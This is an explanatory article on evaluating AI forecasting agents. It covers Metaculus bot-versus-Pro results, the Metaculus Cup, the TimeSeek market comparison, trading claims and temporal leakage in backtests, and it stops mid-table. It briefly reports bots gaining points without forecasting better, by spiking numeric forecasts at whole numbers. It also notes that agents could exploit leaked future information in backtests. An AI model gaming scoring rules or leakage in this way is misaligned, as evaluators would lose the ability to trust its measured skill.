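Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered a random 99 of these questions. Metaculus picks Pros for their track record and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days for each question, saw each other's forecasts and could discuss them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so both groups had roughly the same news.

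Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of Pros. It ranks the bots on questions the Pros did not answer and puts the top ten in the bot team, so lucky forecasts in qualifying do not raise the team's score against the Pros. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to the outcome that occurred:

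Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 70% and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7), or −15.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
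|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The first four results are now mainly of historical interest, since the bots ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3. They are also hard to compare with each other. The bot team had nine members in the first comparison, according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, and one in the second. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and the 2025 tournaments added numeric and multiple-choice ones. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots did much worse on multiple-choice questions (−32.9) than on yes-or-no questions (−14.8).

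The fall from −8.9 to −20.0 therefore doesn't show that bots were getting worse. Metaculus entered the same simple GPT-4o bot in every tournament, and it dropped from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96. This suggests that the field was improving, though the evidence is weak because ranks depend on who enters. The Pros may have improved too. Those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had. The intervals also overlap so much that the bots' true score could have been about −15 throughout.

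The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer, since the two intervals are far apart. Newer models and better harnesses probably each account for part of it. Metaculus enters bots that give different models the same short prompt and a news search. The best of these came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, behind bots with more elaborate designs. When Metaculus launched its FutureEval benchmark in February 2026, it projected that AI would pass the Pros in mid-2027. The benchmark's trend line follows models with a standard prompt, but the more elaborate bots had nearly caught up with the Pros in the tournament already under way.

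Neither 2026 result proves that the teams are equally good. The spring interval ranges from the bots giving the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros to giving it about 2% more. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they did better. The average gap was even smaller in summer, but Wilson found that the change since spring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

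Individual bots did less well against the Pros. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, but in summer only four did. This comparison slightly favours the Pros, because each of them could see the other nine forecasts before settling on their own, while the bots worked alone. Combining forecasts afterwards therefore helps the bots more than the Pros. The best bot of the spring qualifying round scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weak bots makes a team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. The near-tie is between ten experts and ten carefully chosen bots, so a user who picks a bot at random should expect much worse forecasts.

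### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is Metaculus's most popular contest for people, and bots may enter but cannot win prizes. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. A bot won it on 5 September. Other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

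The Cup and the Pro tournament measure different things:

| | Pros against bots, spring 2026 | Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two teams of ten | Individual entrants |
| Entry | Pros by record, bots by qualifying score | Open |
| Questions | 99 | About 50 |
| Scoring | One forecast, when the question closes | Accuracy over the life of the question |
| Longest lead time | Under five months | About four months |

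The best human forecasters may not have entered the Cup, so a bot can win it without competing against them. Entrants also vary in how many questions they answer. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Most of the people it beat had answered too few questions to collect many points.

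The Cup also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for longer, so they benefit from updating whenever news arrives. This suits software, which can check every question every day. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Such diligence is useful to anyone who wants current forecasts. But a person who made one equally good forecast and then stopped updating it would finish lower, so the Cup's ranking reflects persistence as well as judgment.

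With about 50 questions, luck matters a great deal. Midway through the summer Cup, only two of the people and two of the AI systems from spring's top ten were again in the top ten, and Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's bots, was 40th. Liang's bot was also leading a bots-only Metaculus contest in September, which is some evidence that his win was not just luck.

### Why a contest rewards gambling

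Paleka and colleagues' example of the forecaster who treats one election winner as certain applies to any contest judged by who came first. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every question in a contest depends on a single coin toss. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who answers as if heads were certain scores 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler wins half the time.

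The problem gets worse with more entrants. If 90 honest forecasters compete on a coin flip with five people who bet on heads and five who bet on tails, a gambler always wins, with a perfect score that depends only on how the coin landed.

The gambler doesn't need to exaggerate much. Someone who answers 60% instead of an honest 50% gets a Brier score of 0.16 or 0.36. The expected score is 0.26, only 0.01 worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, and the gambler still beats every honest forecaster half the time. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does, but they hardly deter this milder gambling.

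The remedy is to test forecasters over several periods that don't overlap and don't depend on the same events, and to average the results. Adding more questions about the same election would not help. If each period has its own coin toss, a gambler must guess well repeatedly to stay ahead of an honest score of 0.25:

| Independent periods | Chance that a gambler at 100% beats the honest forecaster | Chance that a gambler at 60% does |
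|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 25% |

Repeated tests soon expose the reckless gambler, but the mild one still has a fair chance of winning after 20 periods. At three Cups a year, 20 periods would take almost seven years, and developers would replace their models many times in that time.

Real contests are less extreme than a single coin toss. The summer Cup asked about largely unrelated subjects, including data-centre restrictions, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. In its bot tournaments, Metaculus also gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes may be linked, and taking the median of a ten-member team's forecasts largely removes the effect of one member's wild guess. Nothing suggests that Liang's bot gambled. The incentive to gamble is strongest for a startup in the Cup, because first place brings it far more publicity than a steady tenth.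 The summer Cup's top places are therefore weaker evidence of skill than the averages of the Pro and bot teams, even though they attracted more attention.

### Bugs and missed questions

A forecasting agent can reason well and still lose points because its software fails. Jan Flatley-Feldman built nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot of the spring 2026 tournament. In a retrospective, he reported that the bot lost 80 points on one question because of a single mistake about units, and about 150 points because it missed ten questions.

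Metaculus ranks bots by their total points, so a bot that misses a question loses whatever points it would have earned there. Good bots earn about 15 points a question, which is consistent with the loss of 150. In the spring tournament, only 126 points separated eighth and ninth place. A bot from the company FutureSearch had an average score good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st. Its average may have been luck, and the developer may have skipped questions for reasons other than a fault. Still, a high average would be of little use to a customer who needed answers to the remaining questions.

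Some mistakes hurt a bot's score much more than skipping the question would. Bot makers report that their bots sometimes treat an open question as already settled and answer with near certainty. On the logarithmic scale, a bot that gives the actual outcome 1% when its rivals give it 50% scores 100 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.5), or −391 points. The winner of the spring tournament averaged 18.9 points per question, so making up that loss would have taken about 21 questions.

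Shared code can make many bots fail together. In the second quarter of 2025, a large share of the competing bots used the same faulty code to read multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus relaunched the eight affected questions. Two of Metaculus's own bots had been using one account by mistake, so nobody could be sure which model had made the forecasts. Outages at model providers and badly formatted answers also caused gaps in the data.

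When organisers repair such faults, the results measure agents' judgment better but show less about how dependable they are. Metaculus's software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst answers. The same rule applies to people, so it doesn't favour either group, but a business that connects an agent directly to its planning system would have no such filter.

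Some bots have also gained points without forecasting better. When a numeric question could only resolve to a whole number, they submitted forecasts with narrow spikes at the whole numbers and no probability in between. People who draw their forecasts on a screen can't easily do this. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

### Agents and market prices over time

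Tournaments typically take one forecast per question or average forecasts over the question's life, so they don't show when an agent is worth consulting. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested this on 150 yes-or-no Kalshi markets that resolved after October 2025. Ten models made forecasts at five points in each market's life, from just after it opened to just before it closed. Half of the markets lasted 89 days or more. The agents could search the web but were not given the market price.

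The results are skill scores relative to the market price at the same moment, so a positive score beats the price:

| Model | 1% of market's life | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |

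Four of the ten models beat the market price just after the market opened, only Claude still beat it a quarter of the way through, and none did after that. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents can beat the price early because few people have traded, so an agent can find public facts that the price does not yet reflect. By the end, many traders have contributed what they know, and the price changes as news arrives.

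The final column looks catastrophic, but part of the drop comes from the skill score itself. It divides the agent's error by the market's, and the market's error approaches zero as the outcome becomes obvious. Suppose an agent's Brier score is always 0.01 worse than the market's:

| Market's Brier score | Agent's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −1 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | −10 |

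The agent is equally far behind in every row, yet its skill falls from slightly negative to −10. Claude's late score of −0.829 means its error was 1.83 times the market's. If the market's Brier score had been 0.20 at the opening and 0.04 near the close, Claude would have been 0.033 Brier points better than the market at first and 0.033 worse at the end.

The late failure still matters to anyone choosing between the agent and the price, because the price was clearly better than all ten models. The same pattern appeared when Lee and colleagues sorted the forecasts by the market's confidence. Claude's skill was +0.301 when prices were between 40% and 60%, but −0.692 when they were within ten points of 0 or 100%. When Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 points, it won 81% of 68 disagreements in the uncertain group and only 20% of 81 in the near-certain group. So when an agent strongly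 disagrees with a confident market, the agent is probably wrong.

Searching improved every model's overall skill, but it made GPT-5.2 much worse on political questions. There, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, at −0.005, and fell to −0.484 with it. Searching also makes the early success harder to interpret, because TimeSeek is a backtest and relies on date filters to keep later articles out of the results. A leaked article would help an agent most at the opening, when the price contains the least information. Claude's skill at that point was about −0.02 without search and +0.167 with it, so its whole early edge depends on the filter having worked. GPT-5.2 had an early edge even without search, scoring +0.125 without it and +0.085 with it.

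The sample is also small for the number of subgroups it is split into. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and five forecasts on one market are not independent because they share the same outcome. Half of the markets had a trading volume of about $35,000 or less, so beating their opening prices is not comparable to beating the prices in a presidential election market. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure, because nine of the ten models declined at every step.

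### Trading profits as evidence

If agents can beat early prices, their owners should be able to make money by trading on the agents' forecasts. In the best-known case, Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Hindustan Times puts the figure at $1.94 million and reports that it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

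That is a multiple of about 55,000, or a doubling roughly every two weeks. A moderate edge could produce it in principle. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and the true chance of a payout is 60%. The Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, recommends

Stake = (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

as a share of the account, where q is the true probability and p is the price. Here the stake is 20%. The account then grows by about 2% per bet, and some 540 bets in succession, between two and three a day, would turn $35 into $1.94 million. If the true chance were 50%, the same stakes would typically shrink the account by about 2% per bet.

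Such growth has to stop, because the last bets in this calculation would require stakes of nearly $400,000, more than ten times the volume of a typical TimeSeek market. When Astral Codex Ten asked the trader whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. His record is evidence that Kalshi had many small mispriced markets and that an agent could find them quickly. It is much weaker evidence of how accurate the agent would be on a question that somebody else chose.

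Luck is a less likely explanation, but nobody can rule it out from the total alone. In a fair game, no betting strategy has a better than 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying its stake 55,000 times. If a million people staked everything again and again until they reached that multiple or went broke, about 18 of them would succeed without any skill. Few people bet like that, and fees make the odds worse, but an account that went from $35 to nothing would not have made the news. A full list of Summer's bets would settle most of the doubt, since hundreds of modest gains are much harder to get by luck than a dozen or so enormous ones.

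FutureSearch reports more modest results from betting on questions where its AI disagrees with the market. By September, its Kalshi portfolio had grown by 6% since June from a starting value of $100,000. Whether this gain shows skill depends on how many bets produced it. With 100 independent even-odds bets of 1% of the portfolio each, luck alone typically moves the result by 10% in either direction, so a 6% gain would be unremarkable. With 1,000 such bets of 0.1% each, the typical swing is about 3%, and the same gain would be fairly good evidence of skill.

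A founder also told Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one designed so that its value doesn't depend on whether the market as a whole rises or falls. Astral Codex Ten said this might be luck but believed the claim, partly because the company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. A gain of 25% is hard to interpret without knowing the period and the risk. A fund can make small profits for months from bets that rarely fail, then lose them all when one does. These firms also sell forecasts, so they have more reason to publicise a profitable account than one that lost money.

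An agent that beats other forecasters won't necessarily beat market prices, even in finance. Preseen's bot beat every human in Metaculus's Market Pulse, a tournament on financial questions. In TimeSeek, all ten models did worse than the price in financial markets, with skill between −0.217 and −1.232. Preseen's system is more elaborate than TimeSeek's agents, which may explain part of the difference. But a tournament rewards entrants for beating each other, while a trader has to beat a price that already includes professionals' views, and by enough to cover fees.

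Profits also depend on who else is trading. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. If he is right, prices will become more accurate and easy profits will disappear, so an agent that loses money a few years from now could be a better forecaster than one that made large profits in 2026.

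## Backtests, which ask about the past as if it were the future

A live contest can take a season to resolve fifty questions, and by then many entrants have switched to a newer model. Developers who want results sooner run backtests, in which they can score forecasts of past events the same day. They can also rerun the test after every prompt change and compare new models with old ones on identical questions.

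The main danger in a backtest is temporal leakage. Information from after the forecast date can influence which questions are chosen and how they are worded, appear in search results, or already be in the model's memory. Paleka and colleagues, who catalogued these routes in 2025, acknowledge that they cannot prove leakage inflated any published score, but they argue that systems could have exploited it even if nobody intended them to. Later audits measured the effect directly and found that, in the worst cases, leakage cut the Brier score by more than half.

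### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, which settled the question, so a developer building a backtest in 2025 might include it. Nobody could have confirmed a yes until April 2026, when she would have turned 100, so an agent that knew it was taking the test in 2025 could deduce that the answer was no.

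The flaw comes from keeping only questions that have already resolved. One question in the dataset behind Halawi and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It had resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early. In PROPHET, another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for an agent that knew they had resolved by August 2024.

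If an agent would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.2 on such questions, answering them perfectly would lower its overall score by about 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second. Halawi and colleagues treat 0.02 as a large margin. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping a question only if they could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test, but this removes many questions, especially those with distant deadlines.

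Developers who are short of questions often have a language model write them from news published after the forecast date. News mostly reports things that happened, and the resulting questions can be so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand. One question in Daily Oracle, a benchmark built this way, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are like this, though they admit that the judgment is subjective.

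They also measured how much the questions' wording reveals about the answers. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones without any documents. Its training data could not have included the outcomes, yet it got over 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right.

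Writing questions from news also leaves some events out. In 2024, a forecaster could have been asked to predict a company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the answer was zero, but few journalists were still writing about it by the third quarter, so a question writer working from the news would probably not ask about it.

Selecting questions by the available evidence can also remove surprises. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), the market-replay system Hindcast keeps only Polymarket questions on which Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. An agent that trusts Reddit will do better on these questions than on an ordinary sample.

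### Later pages under earlier dates

Turning off search would stop leakage through web pages, but forecasting agents depend on search. When Alur and colleagues removed it from their AIA Forecaster in a live test, the Brier score became 3.6 times as high, a worse score than always answering 50% would give. Most backtests therefore leave search on and use the search engine's date filter.

The date filter relies on the search engine's record of when a page appeared, and publishers often update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Old articles may also have sidebars with new headlines.

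*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. With Google's filter, searches for 71% of 393 questions returned at least one page with important later information, and searches for 41% returned a page that directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55% of 389 questions. A forecaster scored 0.24 with clean documents, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 0.10 with documents that leaked strongly (lower is better). Leakage was worst for dates in 2021 and 2022, probably because older pages had more time to be updated.

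Even correctly dated pages can leak, because a present-day search engine selects which ones to show. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022, the results prominently featured conflict in the Middle East. The date became strongly associated with that conflict only after the attack on Israel in 2023. The same search for "June 18" returned mostly unremarkable pages about the date and no mention of the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that day. An agent could infer from the October 7 results that something was going to happen. Older ranking software or a simple word-matching search would avoid this leak but find worse pages.

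Some developers put a second filter behind the search engine to discard pages that mention later events. In *OracleProto* (2026), an automated audit of 10,000 results that had passed such a filter found leaks in 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 other results. That is a large improvement, but if leaks were scattered at random, an agent that saw 50 results per question would still see a leak on about half of its questions. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, which would make the share lower.

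Discarding a page because it was later updated can also make a test too easy. The earlier version might have contained a confident but mistaken prediction that would have misled an agent at the time, and the filter removes that prediction along with the update.

### What the model remembers

A model's training data may already include the outcome it is asked to predict. Developers usually guard against this by asking only about events after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. But AI companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and do not guarantee that the training data includes nothing later.

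OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model replied that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly replied that the two leaders had met on 15 November in San Francisco. The date could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November meeting, so the answer does not prove that the training data included later events. A company can also add later facts through a model's standing instructions. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

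It is safer to ask only about events after a model's release date, because its training must have ended by then. But this rule leaves few questions for new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so by the end of November a developer would have had only about two months of events to ask about. A strict backtest therefore can't measure how well the newest models forecast a year ahead.

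Telling a model to ignore what happened after a given date does not seem to work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models and 470 resolved Metaculus questions, instructing each model to use only knowledge from before a date that preceded every outcome. If this had worked, the models should have done about equally well on questions that resolved before and after their real knowledge cutoffs. Instead, there was a 52% gap in Brier score in favour of the questions whose outcomes might have been in their training data.

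*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes such failures to the fact that models can't reliably tell when their knowledge dates from. Its alternative, TimeSPEC, breaks a model's reasoning into claims, checks the date of each against sources, and has the model answer again using only the claims that pass.

Some of the advantage on earlier questions may be legitimate, because a model has fresher background knowledge about events near its cutoff than about events long after it, even if it has never seen an outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tries to separate this advantage from leakage. It defines the inflation of a backtest score as the average gap between the model's error and the error of an otherwise identical model trained without the later data. Since developers rarely have that second model, the method estimates the gap from questions on both sides of the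 cutoff, using crowd forecasts to measure difficulty, and then uses the estimate to correct the backtest score.

### From the 2024 claims to AIA Forecaster

In 2024, four papers claimed that language models forecast about as well as human crowds, or better. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* challenged all four. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and disclosed that simple superhuman bots would make much of its work obsolete. Several of its objections rely only on the papers' own numbers.

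*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, by Phan and colleagues, made the boldest claim. Their system used two GPT-4o prompts and a basic search. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, but was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. The result did not seem to replicate when Halawi tried another set of questions. The system also relied on Google's dates to exclude later articles.

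Schoenegger and colleagues declared a group of 12 models equivalent to a human crowd after only 31 questions. They counted two forecasters as equal if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The crowd scored 0.19, so someone who always answered 50%, and scored 0.25, would also have counted as equal. Hsieh and colleagues compared market forecasts from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts made later, and relied on Google's date filter to keep later information out of the models' search results.

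FutureSearch considered Halawi and colleagues' paper by far the best of the four, but objected to its emphasis. The system's average Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149, a gap of 0.03, and the paper described a gap of 0.02 as large. All of these systems ran on models that are now obsolete, so their failures are weak evidence about what agents can do in 2026.

AIA Forecaster's backtest, in which it scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, had better controls. Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. That is enough to put the narrow lead in doubt. If the system would have scored 0.111 without leaks, learning the answers to just under 3% of the questions would have lowered its score to 0.108. Leaks are less likely to have hidden a large gap. If the system would have scored 0.128 without them, it would have had to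 learn the answers to about one question in six to reach 0.108. The backtest therefore gives fair evidence that AIA Forecaster was close to the superforecasters, but no evidence that it was ahead.

The live check on 64 open markets was too small to add much evidence. It also compared AIA Forecaster with market prices, so it couldn't confirm the claim about superforecasters.

### A web frozen while the questions were open

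FutureSearch later built its own backtest, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), and tried to prevent leakage by preparing everything before the outcomes existed. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how software wrote the questions. In late September 2025, research agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents checked each draft for ambiguity, quality and whether software could settle it later. After these checks and another for duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December.

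In January 2026, agents also looked up the answers, with three copies of Gemini 3 Pro working on each question and Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties. An expert checked 100 of the results and found two wrong answers and two questions that had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The agents did worst when they had to infer a no from the absence of news, as with the question of whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list.

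Errors in the answer key punish confident forecasts. Paleka and colleagues worked this out for the logarithmic score, on the assumption that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and that a share η of the answers is wrong at random. A forecaster then does best by keeping every forecast at least this far from 0 and 100%:

t = 2η ÷ (1 + 2η)

If 2% of the answers are wrong, t is 3.8%. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a 1% chance would get a better expected score by reporting 3.8%.

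FutureSearch saved about 10,100 web pages per question as research material. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues dropped some flawed questions and ran agents on the remaining 1,417. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so someone who always answered 29% would have scored about 0.21.

Because the pages do not change, developers can vary one part of an agent and keep the rest fixed. Liptay and colleagues used this to separate research from judgment. They first had four models research the questions themselves in the saved pages. They then gave all four the same research summaries, which Bosse and colleagues had gathered from the live web in October 2025, and did not let them search. These are the Brier scores (lower is better):

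| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus led when it could search and fell behind Gemini when it could not, so its advantage seems to have come from finding better evidence. Judgment also depends on instructions, since with a longer prompt full of forecasting advice, Gemini improved from 0.141 to 0.129 on the summaries, while Opus stayed at 0.131 when it did its own research. Summaries also leave out detail, so judging them differs somewhat from judging the original pages.

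Two of Opus's mistakes illustrate the difference. It gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling bill by the end of 2025. The house passed it on 29 October, shortly before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit. The agent didn't mention COP30 or the climate in any of its 17 searches, so it missed the main reason politicians had to hurry. In a second run, it found the connection but still gave only a 35% chance.

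In the other case, Opus gave a 72% chance that Nigeria's university lecturers would call a new strike, because their leader had said the next stage would be "total". Opus had also read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. The union suspended its existing strike and later signed an agreement. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's worst results and found a serious error of strategic reasoning in only 24, so most of its bad scores came from reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong.

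The Nigerian example also shows that the freeze was not instant. The question covered strikes starting from 15 October, but the agent's notes describe the situation on 21 October, a day before the union suspended the strike. The notes don't reveal the outcome, but the real lead time was about a week shorter than the question's start date implies.

Freezing the web also ties the test to one period. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026, showed signs of knowing the outcomes, so Liptay and colleagues could not test it. Each new generation of models needs new questions and a new collection of pages saved in advance. Agents also cannot reach pages that nobody saved. Wang and colleagues point out that BTF-2's search tool ranks pages by a live Google search before removing those outside the collection, so later events can still affect the ranking.

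### Screening the live web

FABENCH, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, lets agents search without anyone having to save pages for particular questions in advance. Half of the search results come from an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before the forecast date, and half come from a live web search. A language model screens every web page before the agent sees it and withholds any page that contains information from after the forecast date or whose timing is unclear. The screening model is not shown the question or the answer.

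Wang and colleagues contrast this with Agentic Time Machine, another 2026 system that filters live search. Its filter uses both the question and the known answer, so it can remove a legitimate prediction just because it was right. In one case, it withheld a forecast of award nominations that appeared two days before the announcement. It also lets through pages whose dates are uncertain, and one such page misled an agent with a price from the wrong day.

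The first release of FABENCH asks 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with a median lead time of about two months. Wang and colleagues tested eight models, here scored on the Brier Index (higher is better):

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
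| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

The best models score 57 to 58. Someone who always answered 62%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would score 51.5, about the same as the weakest model. Models that read more pages tended to gain more from search. But an earlier test, which posed questions as of 1 March and limited searching more strictly, did not show the same benefit from search. On 232 of those questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without search, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with the screened web.

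The archive results are the most trustworthy because every page in the archive existed before the forecast date. The archive alone provides about four-fifths of the total gain from search, so leaked pages cannot explain most of that gain. The screened web beat the archive by at most 1.5 points for any model, which is a rough upper limit on the gain from leakage if the live web offered at least as much legitimate information as the archive.

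Model memory is harder to rule out. Seven of the eight models came out after 1 July, so the test relies on stated or estimated training cutoffs. Opus 5.5 has the latest cutoff, June 2026, and also scored highest without search. It may have had more recent background knowledge or seen some outcomes, but its score of 55 suggests that neither helped much.

On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, six models with search scored between 1.8 points below the market price and 2.7 points above it, which is rough parity on a small sample. Many of the markets were also thinly traded. Half of the questions that FABENCH took directly from Polymarket had less than about $10,400 in trading. On heavily traded markets, AIA Forecaster had done worse than the market price.

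On 76 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, the models on average did worse than a constant answer of 50%, whether or not they could search. Much of this could be bad luck, because even good forecasters are often on the wrong side of 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said either 78% or 22% would have about the same Brier score as the best agent, and would be on the wrong side 22% of the time.

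To find actual mistakes, Wang and colleagues read the agents' research on eight questions. They identified three kinds of error:

- **Trusting rumours over official statements.** Several models expected India to launch an uncrewed test flight by mid-September because of a launch window reported on social media. The head of the programme had more recently said that it would launch at the end of the year or later.
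- **Following a mistaken consensus.** The models gave a 72–99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, as industry forecasts implied. It earned $43.1 million, less than anyone had published.
- **Applying evidence to the wrong case.** Asked whether the US Mint would release a coin showing Donald Trump, the models relied on the long production schedule of a gold coin and missed a $1 coin on a faster track.

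These examples show how agents can fail but not how often. Following the consensus is also usually sensible, and a good human forecaster might have made the same mistake about *Moana*.

FABENCH allows wider research than a frozen web and is easier to renew, but it is less secure against leaks. When Wang and colleagues had its reviewer recheck 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information in 14 that it had passed the first time. The live search engine's results also change, so nobody can repeat a run exactly. The archive is stable but lacks many company and government pages.

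Some of the questions have the same flaw as those written from news. In the first round, agents searched the open web while writing questions about geopolitics, sports, culture, health and weather, and some could see the outcomes. Wang and colleagues do not say how many questions this affected, but 77 of the 254 questions that agents wrote are on those five subjects. In the second round, the agents used only sources dated before 1 July. Fixed rules set many of the numerical thresholds, which limits how far an agent could bias a question, but the agent still chose which events to ask about.

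### From backtest to live test

*ForecastGym* (2026) offers direct evidence on how much date-filtered search distorts a score. The project saved search results while 60 questions were still open, then searched again after the questions had settled, with date filters switched on:

| Search results | Results that leaked | Questions with the outcome revealed | Brier score |
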